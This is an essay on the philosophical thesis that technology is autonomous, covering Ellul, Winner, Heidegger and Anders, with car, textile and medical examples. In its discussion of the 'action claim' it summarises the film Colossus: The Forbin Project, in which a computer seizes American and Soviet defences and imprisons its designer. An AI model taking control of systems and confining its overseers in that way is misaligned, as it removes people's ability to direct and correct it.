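# The autonomy of technology: the thesis that technical systems direct themselves, and its bearing on AI

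## What it means to call technology autonomous

The autonomy of technology is the thesis that modern technology follows its own course, which people do not direct even though they build and run every part of it. Its best-known defender is Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and theologian who taught at Bordeaux. Ellul wrote about "technique", which covers every method that people choose for its efficiency, including filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines such as lathes. The French Catholic site Aleteia, in an article on a safety researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, quotes Ellul as saying that technique has freed itself from the economy, politics, culture, morality and, in the end, humanity itself.

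In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner gathered statements similar to Ellul's from physicists, biologists, economists and novelists. He used "autonomous technology" as a deliberately broad label for all views on which technology is somehow out of human control. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought that nations strong in science and engineering had gained such a lead that the others had to follow, whatever their traditions. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned that Americans were becoming servants, in thought as well as in action, of a machine they had built to serve them. A reader could accept Heisenberg's remark about rivalry between nations and still reject Galbraith's about how people think.

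### A word from moral philosophy

Autonomy means self-government. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives to itself, and heteronomous when something outside it, such as the causal laws of nature, rules it. Winner points out that a tool, unlike a will, ought to be heteronomous, governed by the will of the person who uses it. To call technology autonomous is to deny that the user's will still governs it, which raises the question of what has become of that will. Ellul answered, "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." Winner describes this as a one-for-one exchange between human and technical autonomy.

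The borrowing from Kant is loose. Technique has no will, and a process driven by cause and effect is Kant's own model of heteronomy, so the only part of his idea that carries over is that nobody outside the process governs it. The one-for-one exchange doesn't follow from the definition either, since farmers cannot control the weather and are no less free, in Kant's sense, for that. Ellul needs the further premise that technique shapes the will itself, which he did hold. In a 1983 essay excerpted in *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, he argues that people who grow up among techniques, learn to cross the street by traffic lights and train for technical jobs cannot then master technique with any independence. That may be true, but it is a claim about upbringing and work that needs its own evidence.

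Winner grants that the idea looks bizarre. He takes it seriously because it challenges three assumptions that most people make about their own products: that they understand what they make, that they control it, and that it is a neutral means, good or bad according to its use. He questions the first by pointing to specialisation, since each expert knows only a small part of modern technology and most people cannot repair the things they depend on. He questions the second by citing weapons systems, freeways and power networks that seem to expand regardless of what anyone intends, and side effects that nobody planned. He challenges the third by asking who would call the machinery of the industrial age neutral towards the ideals of medieval society.

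These attacks do not support the case for autonomy equally well. No one person understands an airliner, but the firm that builds it may understand it perfectly well, because its engineers pool what they know. A technology can also favour some ends over others while doing exactly what its owner wants. A castle, for example, was not neutral, but it served the purposes of the lord who built it. The attack on control matters most, although "control" is also a vague word.

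### Four claims

Someone who calls technology autonomous may mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

The development claim is that existing technology, rather than anyone's choice, determines what gets invented and in what order. Multiple invention, where two or more people independently make the same thing at about the same time, supports the claim because it suggests that the state of the art determined the date, not the inventor. Long delays count against it. If all the parts of a device were available for centuries before anyone combined them, something besides technology was missing. Research that stopped because researchers or their funders decided to stop would also count against it. Winner gives an example with evidence for both sides. In 1974 an international group of molecular biologists called a moratorium on some of their own DNA research, the first such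 pause in memory. By the following year they had decided that existing safeguards were good enough and resumed work. The moratorium shows that they could choose to stop. That it was short gives some support to the development claim, although resuming was also a decision.

The adoption claim holds that a technique that works and gives an advantage will come into use, regardless of a society's values or laws. Evidence for it would be a society adopting a technique that its own religion or law condemned, and evidence against it would be people leaving unused a technique they knew and could have profited from. An apparent counterexample comes from Hero of Alexandria, an engineer of antiquity who devised a simple steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, and the cart was used only to wheel a god onto the stage in plays. But Winner thinks such devices had little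 utility in their setting, and the historian E. J. Dijksterhuis argued that slavery lessened the need for machines. If so, the engine gave no advantage and does not refute the claim. However, if only the techniques people adopt count as advantageous, no case could refute it, so a fair test has to measure the advantage before looking at adoption.

The adaptation claim is that once a technology is in place, institutions and people reshape their aims to fit it. Side effects and new habits are not enough to establish this, because the aims have to change. A clear case in favour would be a school that buys a testing system to check on its teaching and, some years later, teaches whatever the system can test. It would be a case against the claim if the school noticed the drift and got rid of the system.

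The action claim is that some particular machines act on aims or choices that no person set or supervises. For a long time the clearest cases came from fiction. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which Winner discusses, a giant computer takes over the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union and locks up its own designer. A record of a machine pursuing something nobody had asked for, while nobody was checking, would be real evidence for the claim, and a record that traced each step back to an instruction or an approval would be evidence against it. A breakdown such as a boiler explosion proves nothing either way, because the boiler has no aim. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a volition of their own and make servants of their makers, but his objection applies only to the action claim. Winner reads stories of living machines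 as symbols, in which the machine's strange life is human life that people have put there.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the rest. Inventions might arrive in a fixed order while each society chooses which ones to use. J. Robert Oppenheimer came close to this view when a security board questioned him in 1954 about the hydrogen bomb. He said that once he saw how to make the bomb, it was clear that one had to make it, and that what to do with it afterwards was a separate problem. Ellul himself notes in *The Technological System* (1977) that most of the electronic methods of fighting in Vietnam were already long known when the Nixon doctrine gave them a leading role.

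Conversely, governments might decide what gets invented and still find that nobody can do without the result. Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026), a restatement of Ellul's sociology, traces the electronic computer to the Allies' need for ballistic calculations in the Second World War, and describes its spread over the next fifty years into offices of every kind and then into almost every home. A society could also adopt a technology knowingly and freely, then discover a generation later that its own aims had shifted. One laboratory might build a machine that acts on its own, making the action claim true, while every government remained able to ban it. And invention, adoption and adaptation might all escape direction even if no machine were more sophisticated than a power loom.

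### The motor car

For the car, the development claim would be that once engineers had small petrol engines and good machine tools, somebody was bound to build one soon. In its favour, Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler independently built petrol-driven vehicles in Germany within about a year of each other, in 1885 and 1886. But steam and electric cars sold alongside petrol ones around 1900, so the technology of the day allowed at least three kinds of car and did not determine which would win.

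Proponents of the adoption claim have to explain why countries with very different governments and religions nearly all took up the car despite the deaths on the roads. They can answer that the car gave its owner speed and range, and that a haulage firm that kept its horses lost business to one that bought lorries. A town that shut cars out and did not suffer for it would be evidence against the claim.

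The case for adaptation is stronger. Winner lists manufacture, repair, fuel and highways among the thousands of things a society has to supply before cars can work in it, and he concludes that whoever chooses a means must also provide the means it depends on. Elwell adds pollution, congestion and urban sprawl, which require more engineering. Homes and shops spread out along the roads until a person without a car has trouble getting to work, and planners who set out to help people reach places may end up trying to speed the traffic. Hardly anyone who bought a car chose these results. Still, Winner's "must" applies only as long as a society wants to drive, and a city can close streets if it is willing to accept the consequences. Winner replies that people come to see such means as necessities, and then anyone who proposes to do without them looks stupid or mad.

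An ordinary car does not meet the action claim, because the driver picks the destination and steers. An empty car rolling down a hill is out of control, but it has no aim. A driverless car comes closer, because its software determines when to brake without a person's approval, but a passenger has still chosen the destination.

### Autonomy and determinism

Writers often conflate autonomy with technological determinism, the view that technology is a main cause of social change. In Winner's account, the strongest form of determinism rests on two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of change in society. Both hypotheses concern technology's effects on society, not what drives technology itself. A ruler who believed both could build railways in order to break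 up the old villages, and would be in full control while doing it.

Technology could also be autonomous with very little determinism, if a technical tradition developed by its own logic but hardly affected the society around it. Winner mentions Hellenistic civilisation and medieval Islam as places where sophisticated technical knowledge had no profound effect on social practice, which at least shows that the effect is not automatic. The two theses are closest in the adaptation claim, which is also about effects but is narrower than determinism because it concerns people's aims.

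Once the claims are separated, the usual objections to determinism apply to different ones. Japanese tools and technical arrangements reflect Japanese culture, which counts against the development claim. The remark that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to walk through it contradicts the adoption claim. The complaint that no one can isolate a single cause of social change among climate, religion, markets and other factors counts against determinism but doesn't affect the development and action claims.

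A writer can endorse technological determinism without thinking that technology is autonomous. Karl Marx wrote that the handmill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam mill society with the industrial capitalist, which is a strongly determinist claim, but he did not think that technology had escaped everyone's control.

### Independent of whom?

*Capital* describes the factory as a mechanical monster and the worker as its living appendage, but the monster has a "master", the capitalist who owns it and profits by it. Technology is therefore independent of the individual worker but controlled by a class. Ellul and the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse see no such master. In Winner's summary of their view, a ruling elite enjoys a comfortable position but does not set technology's course, and any other group in its place would have to follow the same one. This is the much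 larger claim that technology is independent of institutions. An obvious test is to change the owners or the government and see whether the technology changes direction. Seymour Melman, who wrote on the American military economy in *Pentagon Capitalism*, disliked the whole approach. He said that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and thought it more useful to identify the top decision-makers and how they exercise control.

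Ellul goes further, claiming that technique is independent of all human decisions taken together. In the 1983 essay that The Frailest Thing excerpts, he complains that those who want humanity to master technique never specify which humans they mean. He says that politicians for the most part cannot grasp it, and that the specialist understands, and the citizen uses, only an infinitesimal part of it. Classes and other collectivities, if they exist at all, are ignorant of technique as a system, and councils of wise men have often met only to demonstrate their own importance. Ellul concludes that no one knows who is to take control of technique.

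Winner's question is a good one, but his argument works by elimination, which is not enough to establish his conclusion. No speaker controls the English language, yet it consists entirely of what speakers do. Similarly, technical growth would end as soon as everyone stopped working on it. Winner concedes as much when he calls that growth the ongoing work of thousands of people in science and engineering. A weaker claim may well be true at this level, namely that people have no working procedure for deciding together to change direction, and a researcher who stops alone leaves the work to somebody else.

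Ellul accepted that technique depends on other things. In *The Technological System*, he answers readers who thought he was claiming absolute autonomy by comparing technique to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it pleases among other states but is still very different from a colony. A government can halt technical progress, and a lack of money can hold it back. But in his view neither politics nor economics can set its direction, and a government that defies a technical imperative will eventually ruin itself. Refuting him would therefore take a lasting ban in a country that went on to prosper, not just a single successful ban.

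## Ellul: technique as a system that obeys its own laws

Ellul expected a government that defied technique to ruin itself because, by his definition, it would be giving up far more than machines. He set out this theory in *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964), the English translation of a book he had published in France ten years earlier. *Technique and Control*, by the sociologist Frank Elwell, recounts that Aldous Huxley recommended the French original to an American research centre, and that the publisher Knopf had it translated on the centre's advice.

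### What counts as technique

Ellul defines technique as the totality of methods that people have arrived at by reasoning and that have absolute efficiency, at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. A baker may work as her mother did and never compare her method with another. Ellul calls this a technical operation and distinguishes it from the technical phenomenon, which begins when somebody tries several ways of baking, measures the results and makes the best one standard. The phrase "at a given stage of development" means that a better method may later replace that one.

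Ellul says little about machines because he thinks his readers know them well enough. He finds technique in offices too. As Elwell describes it, a technician in any organisation analyses the problem, considers the available means, estimates each one's cost and chance of success, and recommends the best to a superior. An official planning vaccine distribution does this, as does an engineer choosing a pump. Ellul thought an army's power depended at least as much on how it organised its supplies as on its weapons. In his account, states had worked out most of their new methods of budgeting, taxing and recruiting before factory machines became common.

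Propaganda counts as technique because propagandists also choose their means by results, though they work on people's beliefs. Ellul groups it with advertising, teaching methods and vocational guidance as "human techniques". He also includes amusement, as when a man goes to the cinema after a day of constant pressure and for an hour or two imagines himself as the hero who kills the villain. Ellul grants that this escape answers a need of the crowd and that nobody plans it as a propagandist plans a campaign. It therefore fits his definition badly, because an unplanned effect is not a method that anyone reasoned out. He sometimes uses "technique" more broadly than he defines it, which is one reason he finds it almost everywhere.

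Elwell reads Ellul's theory as an independently reached version of what the German sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation, the growing dominance of goal-directed calculation over tradition, emotion and values. In *Technique and Control*, Elwell describes propaganda and advertising as tools that organisations developed to make people act in line with the organisations' goals. He also holds that technique puts great power in the hands of elites. On this reading, some people are using technique successfully, which is hard to reconcile with Ellul's view that no elite sets its course.

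### The traits of modern technique

Ellul treats two traits of modern technique, its rationality and its artificiality, as fairly obvious. The others need more argument.

Ellul uses "automatism of choice" to mean that once measurement has shown which method is the most efficient, nobody really chooses it. A person comparing two methods only records which figure is larger, and four is greater than three whatever anyone feels about it. In his example, when surgeons become able to perform an operation that used to be impossible, they do not deliberate about whether to adopt it, because it is now part of surgery.

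Self-augmentation is growth through a mass of small improvements. Thousands of people in every field refine some detail of their own work, and none of them plans the total. Ellul gives the example of the internal combustion engine, which made new kinds of transport and new military strategies possible. Problems also drive the process. When people grind up food waste in the kitchen sink, the waste pollutes rivers and kills fish, and towns then need better water treatment. Ellul's two laws are that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it grows geometrically. He argues that the individual's part shrinks as this happens, and compares the individual to a slug that starts a slot machine but has no further role in what it does.

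Unity, or "monism" in the translation, means that all techniques share one form and that nobody can accept a technique while refusing some of its uses. Ellul's example is the police, who begin with telephone taps, files on suspects and crowd control. To catch every criminal they have to know more, so they extend their surveillance until they are watching everybody, and no tyrant needs to order it. Elwell thinks that phone tracking and facial recognition confirm the forecast. They show that Ellul was right about the direction of change, but not whether it came from the needs of police work or from what governments wanted.

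Universality is both geographical and social. Bigger ships need bigger harbours, so every country that wants the trade has to build the same kind of port. Elwell gives a recent social example from the United States, where nursing homes, assisted living and day centres have increasingly replaced the care of old people by families and neighbours.

Ellul's discussion of autonomy draws on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch. Taylor regarded the industrial plant as a closed organism and an end in itself, and he did not study what it produced or why. Ellul extends this view to technique as a whole. But Taylor could ignore a factory's purpose because its owner had already settled it, so his view of the plant as closed is poor evidence that the firm running it has no direction.

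Ellul habitually writes that technique selects, demands or refuses. Each of these sentences should be translatable into one about people. For example, "technique selects the best means" becomes "people who compare means by their efficiency nearly always adopt the most efficient one", which someone could check. The translation also raises the questions of why people compare means that way and whether their employers, governments or churches could get them to stop.

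### Economy, state and culture

Ellul thought capitalism often slowed technical progress, although most observers think it speeds progress up. Firms keep old machines until they have paid for them, and use patents to protect a monopoly on a worse product. If technique were only an expression of the profit motive, the two would not conflict in this way. He expected technique to prevail, and agreed with Marx that technical progress would eventually crush capitalism. His reason was that people now question everything else, "God first of all", but not technical progress. In his view, changing to socialism would not help the workers, who would still have to move to suit the economy. When a new machine displaces several hundred of them, the capitalist leaves them to look for other jobs, while the socialist sends them to another part of the country.

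Seventy years later capitalism has not been crushed, and the brakes that Ellul lists are all cases of owners deciding what gets used. Ellul also counts as part of self-augmentation the loop in which rich countries invest in technique, grow richer and invest more. Elwell, a sympathetic reader, replies that this loop is the capitalist system, and that Ellul plays down the role of capital, which still drives much of the growth of technique. If Elwell is right, technique is not independent of the economy in the sense Ellul wanted. The narrower claim that technical growth does not need private ownership still holds, since Soviet planners pursued it just as hard.

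Ellul argues that expert advice makes political decisions a formality. Specialists study a problem and find the efficient answer. The politician may accept it or try something else at his own risk, but only the first option looks reasonable. He adds that states also want techniques for the power they bring, and that an economy full of interlocking techniques needs a strong state to coordinate it. Governments therefore grow along with technique and have little reason to oppose it.

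This works well for a sewer, where everyone wants the same thing and the engineers agree. But for an airport, economists, acousticians and ecologists will recommend different things to the same minister, who then has a real decision to make. American law on environmental impact assessment makes such disagreement part of the procedure by requiring officials to compare a proposal with its alternatives. Elwell objects, in Ellul's spirit, that impact assessments are techniques too and never capture all the consequences. Both points are true, but an assessment can still stop a road from being built.

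Ellul makes his most sweeping claims about culture. He writes that modern technique does not pour new wine into old bottles, because "the old bottles are all being broken." He says technique spread through war and commerce. Colonial armies brought European weapons and drill to peoples who learned to use them and later turned them against the colonisers. Traders looked for raw materials, cheap labour and markets, and foreign students took technical training home from American universities.

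This history is largely right about the destruction, but it is little evidence of autonomy, because people adopting European methods under European guns does not show that efficient methods spread by themselves. Better evidence comes from after independence, when the new governments could have dropped their former rulers' techniques but mostly extended them. Even then, they were under pressure from armed neighbours and foreign buyers.

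### How technique escapes moral judgment and supplies its own

Ellul makes two claims about morality that seem to contradict each other. Technique accepts no moral judgment, and it creates a morality.

The first argument rests on how technicians work. They need goals that everyone who measures will agree on, and ethics does not provide any. Ellul writes in a footnote that moral systems differ, and that each depends on the refinement of the individual conscience, which is too subjective for technical methods. He compares the moral ideals of the early modern period to the cast-iron flowers that manufacturers once put on sewing machines. The first modern political and economic techniques came with theories of rights, liberty and justice, which people gave up when they got in the way and then forgot.

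People still want to know what all the technical effort is for. According to Ellul, the aims of technology were clear enough a century and a half ago and have since faded from view. Technicians notice this and propose to recover the aims scientifically, by measuring human needs. They leave out whatever they cannot express in numbers, and what remains becomes the standard of a good life. Being well adjusted and productive then counts as being good, and Ellul predicted that people will eventually think it wrong even to aspire to live otherwise. People also transfer their sense of the sacred from the old gods to technique. Outside standards lose their influence because people have started to take their standards from technique.

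Medical research is a hard case for this argument. The quickest way to learn how a disease develops may be to infect people without telling them, and doctors have done it. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires the subject's voluntary consent, and ethics committees now reject efficient experiments that lack it. Ellul could answer that consent forms and committee procedures have turned a moral rule into one more administrative technique. He would have a point, but the rule still slows researchers and deprives them of some results, and they mostly accept it, which contradicts his first claim.

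### What self-augmentation requires

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner restates self-augmentation in a way that removes most of the mystery. In his reconstruction, technical growth will continue without direction as long as people everywhere are willing to seek out and use innovations, every technical field has organised research, and there is a stock of existing techniques for people to modify and combine.

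Ellul's own history shows that people have been less widely willing to innovate than the condition requires. Guilds forbade their members to use available inventions. Most people in premodern societies preferred consuming less to working more. In the nineteenth century, much of the working class opposed the new techniques and accepted them only after gaining shorter hours and cheaper goods. Ellul explains the change by accumulated experience, a growing population, a stable but flexible economy and, above all, the loosening of religious and social ties. In England, for instance, landowners fenced off the common land and drove peasants into the towns, away from the families and villages that had protected them from the market. If willingness to innovate had social causes, it could also fade for social reasons. But growth does not require everybody to be willing, since a few eager firms or armies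 may be enough if the others feel they have to keep up.

Organised research exists in nearly every technical field, but it depends on funders, who can withdraw their money. In 1993 the United States Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after about two billion dollars had been spent on it. Physicists near Geneva still found the Higgs boson, one of the cancelled collider's main targets, in 2012, which fits Ellul's view that technique advances by its own laws. But the Geneva machine reaches only about a third of the energy planned for Texas, so the cancellation did close off a line of research for decades. If AI systems come to do most research, the wishes of researchers will matter less and those of funders more.

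The third condition is the safest, and simple arithmetic partly supports Ellul's law of geometric growth. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, rises with the square of n, which is slower than geometric growth. If combinations of any size count, there are about 2ⁿ of them, and each new technique doubles the total. But almost all of these possible combinations are useless, and somebody has to spend time finding the few that work.

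Ellul uses the textile industry to show how one technique creates a need for another, but meeting that need can take decades. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny about thirty years later. As yarn became plentiful, weaving became the bottleneck, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785. (Elwell dates the shuttle to 1773 and says it produced a surplus of yarn, which reverses its effect.) Each machine created demand for the next, but that demand did not itself produce the next machine, since spinners waited a generation for the jenny.

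### The computer and the technological system

In 1954 Ellul saw the unity of technique as partly a matter of resemblance, since a radio and an office building had something in common that a tree lacked. His later book *The Technological System* describes a stronger unity, that of a system. He defines a system as a set of elements related so that a change in one affects the rest. These elements also combine more readily with each other than with anything outside the system.

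Ellul thought the computer had made technique a system in this sense. Railways, telephone networks, power grids, banks and police forces had each grown into a large organisation with its own methods and records. Computers let them exchange information continuously, so that each could adjust to the others. When a power station fails, for example, the grid operator's computers can call on other stations without their managers having to meet. He claimed that no person, committee or constitution could have joined so many separate techniques, and that computers did it through the flow of data.

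Ellul argues that the technical system as a whole lacks feedback, though he knew that individual machines have it. *The Technological Society* quotes a description of the automatic pilot, in which a deviation from the course itself triggers the correction. In the wider system, each harm leads to another layer of technique. When cars pollute a city's air, engineers add a filter and planners add a bypass, but nobody reconsiders the decision that filled the city with cars.

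Elwell thinks the later books mostly rehash the earlier ones, with more detail and "few new insights". *Technique and Control* also reports that citations of *The Technological Society* rose from 98 in 1989 to 352 in 2020, while scholars cited its sequel only moderately. The sequel seems to deserve more credit, because its claims are easier to check. Anyone can trace the connections between a bank and a power grid and see what happens when one fails, but a radio's resemblance to an office building is a matter of taste. The point about feedback can also be tested. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains, doctors and chemists measured the damage, and one government after another responded by removing the lead at the source. This feedback took nearly a century, ending in 2021 when Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for ordinary cars.

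### Science, invention and the meaning of efficiency

Critics often object that Ellul merges science with technique, though he argues that the two began separately. In his account, tinkerers made most of the early machines, and science joined in only late in the nineteenth century, after which technical needs came to determine its funding and aims. But some research still follows its own questions. The mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud in 1940 that number theory had no practical use, and in the 1970s it became the basis of widely used codes. Those codes relied on work that no technical need had prompted, which weakens the idea that technique grows only out of itself. The example doesn't show that anyone controls technique, however, since nobody had planned the connection between number theory and codes.

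Another objection is that invention is much less orderly than the idea of steady accumulation implies. Ellul himself reports almost no technical development in the sixteenth century, right after the century of the printing press. His last chapter repeats forecasts by American and Soviet scientists that by 2000 trips to the Moon would be commonplace and all food would be synthetic. Astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, but nobody was travelling there in 2000. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours from the 1970s until 2003, when the airlines withdrew it without a replacement. Ellul could reply that engineers still know how to build such aircraft and that Concorde was too expensive to be the efficient choice. The appeal to expense raises the most damaging objection to his thesis.

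Efficiency compares what a method yields with what it uses, so somebody has to decide which results and which inputs to count. Suppose a mill owner has looms that are fully paid for and cost six pounds to run for each bolt of cloth. New looms would cost four pounds a bolt to run and three pounds a bolt to buy. An engineer who looks only at running costs prefers the new looms. The owner, who also counts the purchase price, compares seven pounds with six and keeps the old ones. Ellul would say that capitalism is holding technique back here, but the owner has chosen the most efficient means of making money. Ellul's own examples also suggest that the best means depends on the job. He notes that the French air force had thirteen subtypes of aircraft and that one refiner sold fifteen lubricating oils for cars.

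A common measure would solve the problem, and Ellul proposes one in *The Technological Society*: "The only thing that matters technically is yield, production." But yield has to be a yield of something, and in surgery, the field from which Ellul took his example of automatism, survival rates don't always determine which operation is better. Trials that the American surgeon Bernard Fisher led from the 1970s found that women with early breast cancer lived as long after surgeons removed only the tumour as after they removed the whole breast. If only the tumour was removed, the cancer was more likely to come back in the breast without radiotherapy. A woman choosing between the operations therefore has to decide how much she minds losing the breast, having radiotherapy or risking a second operation.

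Automatism therefore holds only after people have chosen a goal and a way to measure it. Ellul would reply that hardly anyone chooses goals freely any more, because people adopt goals that their techniques can serve. He may be right, but then his case depends more on the adaptation claim than on automatism.

Ellul generally answered critics by saying that he was describing the whole, not each part. In the foreword to the American edition, he says that he studies collective processes as a sociologist and does not deny that individuals act freely within them. This is a fair defence against isolated counterexamples, since one aircraft that disappears without a successor no more refutes a general trend than one cold summer refutes a warming climate. The defence does not help with efficiency, because if the parts have no common measure, adding them together will not produce one.

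He also said in the foreword that the book described what would probably happen if people did not pull themselves together and assert themselves. He allowed that a general war, a widespread awakening to the danger or an act of God could change the outcome. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* argues that it is unjust and superficial to call him a doomsayer, since his other writings and religious commitments show a message of freedom and hope. Yet the last chapter of Ellul's book opens by calling it "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." These views are consistent if he means that people can break the tendency but almost certainly won't. His "laws" of technique would then be forecasts of how people will behave, and they would fail if enough people behaved differently.

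## Heidegger, Anders, Gehlen and Schelsky: the German versions

Ellul built his case on what engineers, officials and advertisers do. Four German writers of the same period reached similar conclusions from other starting points. Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) began with how things appear to people, his former student Günther Anders (1902–1992) with the hydrogen bomb, Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) with human biology, and Helmut Schelsky (1912–1984), once Gehlen's assistant, with the work of government. They did not form a school, and they disagreed about whether the development they described was a disaster. Heidegger, Gehlen and Schelsky had joined the Nazi party, whereas Anders, who came from a Jewish family, fled Germany in 1933.

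### Heidegger on enframing

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger starts from the usual definition of technology as a means that people make and use for their own ends. He calls this definition correct, even for a jet aircraft or a power station, but thinks it leaves out what matters most. He worked out the essay's themes in a lecture at Bremen in December 1949 and published the essay in 1954.

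Heidegger's argument begins with a silver chalice. The silver, the shape, the rite that the chalice will serve and the silversmith are all responsible for it. The silversmith's part is to consider the other three together so that a finished chalice can appear. Making therefore brings into view something that was not there to see before, which Heidegger calls "revealing". He points out that the Greek word *techne* named a kind of knowledge as well as a manual skill. For him, having a technology partly means understanding the world in a certain way.

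Heidegger argues that with modern technology, people reveal things by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. A mining company sees land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal so that it is on hand to raise steam for a factory. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined the two banks and left the river alone, but a hydroelectric plant makes the river part of its works, as a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger grants that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, but only as a sight that the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups.

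He calls whatever stands ready in this way "standing-reserve" (*Bestand*, the ordinary word for stock). "Enframing" (*Gestell*, ordinarily a rack or frame) is the way of revealing in which everything shows up as standing-reserve. It is not a machine or a collection of machines. Heidegger describes the machine as "completely unautonomous" because, for example, an airliner on the runway is what it is only as part of the ordering of transport.

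Heidegger argues that people do the mining and the damming, but nobody decided that the world should appear as stock. He compares this to Plato, who responded to things showing themselves in the light of Ideas but did not cause them to do so. A forester today may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but the timber he measures now counts as cellulose for paper mills, and he works to their orders whether he knows it or not. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because any decision about a forest already relies on some idea of what a forest is, and nobody can choose all such ideas from scratch. But people may still be able to change one of them on purpose.

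The argument explains why Heidegger expects so little from better control. Suppose a government creates a board to divide the Rhine's water more sensibly among power stations, barges and farms. The board has to measure the river, forecast its flow and hold water ready, and Heidegger regards regulating and securing as the chief marks of enframing. The better the board does its job, the more completely the river becomes stock. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) adds that technology only seems to be a means in human hands, and that people are in fact ordered to help it along.

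Heidegger's main fear is that ordering will drive out every other way of seeing, until people count themselves as stock too. He finds signs of this in talk of human resources and of a clinic's supply of patients, and it worries him more than the danger that machines will kill people. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of people taking holidays to recharge their batteries, so that they can be more productive when they return.

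Heidegger denies that any of this is "a fate that compels". He thinks people can recognise enframing as one way of seeing among others, and that doing so already makes them freer. He also thinks human activity can never counter the danger directly. He places some hope in art, which the Greeks also called *techne* and which brings things into view without treating them as resources to be stored, though he says no one can tell whether art will succeed.

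The history of whaling suggests that Heidegger was too pessimistic about human activity and may have been right about art. Whalers had long seen whales as barrels of oil. In 1970 the American biologist Roger Payne released a record of humpback songs, campaigners used it to change how the public saw whales, and in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling. Cheap substitutes for whale oil also helped. A follower of Heidegger could object that the whale has since become stock for the whale-watching trade, but if every change of view counts as more enframing, no evidence could count against the theory.

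### Can Heidegger tell one device from another?

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg objected that Heidegger writes so abstractly that he cannot distinguish electricity from atom bombs, or farming methods from the Holocaust. Feenberg had good grounds for the second example, because Heidegger said in the Bremen lecture that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Heidegger kept the remark about agriculture in the published essay but dropped the comparison. A theory that treats mechanised farming and extermination camps as essentially the same leaves out nearly everything that anyone needs to know about either.

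Heidegger's published text suggests a reply. He writes that enframing is not a general class that includes the steam turbine, the radio transmitter and the cyclotron, and he rejects the suspicion that he has invented a "mythological abstraction". A defender can grant that a coal-fired station and a wind farm differ in smoke, cost and safety, and that planners ought to care about these differences. But planners consider both because they ask how a valley can supply energy, which a villager in 1300 would never have asked. On this reading, Heidegger wants to explain how that question came to seem obvious, and his theory can do so without ranking power stations.

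The reply is fair, but it limits Heidegger's argument. If enframing has no bearing on which power station to build, it also has no bearing on whether stricter rules would make power stations safer, so Heidegger has no argument against control as a remedy for ordinary dangers. He also relies on differences between devices when it suits him. He excuses the windmill because it stores no energy, yet medieval millers dammed streams into ponds to store water. Either the miller was already treating the stream as stock, in which case enframing is much older than modern technology, or storage does not make the difference Heidegger says it makes.

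### Anders: making more than anyone can imagine

Anders accepted that some products could be worse than others. His main book was published in German in 1956, but the first full English translation, by Christopher John Müller, appeared only in December 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human* (Anders, 2025). Earlier references in English call it *The Obsolescence of Man*. In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, a long discussion of the translation for a socialist magazine, Dawsey (2026) identifies the book's central idea as the "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who gave people fire.

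Anders thought that some human faculties stretch much further than others. People can now make almost anything, but their ability to imagine, feel and take responsibility has hardly grown. He lists gaps between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body. His main example is the hydrogen bomb. A person can mourn one death, or perhaps ten, but not a hundred thousand, although the crew that drops the bomb may need no more effort to kill a hundred thousand people than to kill ten. Anders insists that these gaps affect everyone, whatever their rank.

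People can control something only if they can foresee where it is going and care about the result. If they can do neither with their products, they will go on producing without control. In 1956 Anders concluded that "technology has become our fate today" and had taken the place Marx gave to the economy. In his second volume, published in 1980, he went further and called technology the subject of history, in which people merely take part.

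The gap supports only the weaker conclusion, that people steer technology badly. Calling technology the subject of history implies that something else does the steering. People can also act on figures they cannot picture. A health minister who cannot imagine ten thousand deaths can still pay for a vaccine that prevents them. Anders would say, correctly, that knowing a number is not the same as having a conscience about it, but knowing the number is often enough for the minister to buy the vaccine.

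Anders did think that people could stretch their capacity to feel, and his chapter on the bomb includes a section on developing the moral imagination. Ronald Reagan's response to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, offers some evidence for this. After watching it in October 1983, he wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. The film was at most one influence among many, but it affected Reagan in the way Anders hoped imagination would, even though Anders blamed television for turning the world into a phantom.

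Anders wanted people to accept or reject each product individually, so his theory can guide action in a way that Heidegger's cannot. Dawsey's main complaint is that Anders separates technology from capitalism. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and Dawsey asks what has become of competition, profit and the people who might resist in this account. Anders is right about the victims, since a hydrogen bomb does not spare one class. But a failure of imagination common to all humanity does not explain why only a few governments ever ordered such bombs.

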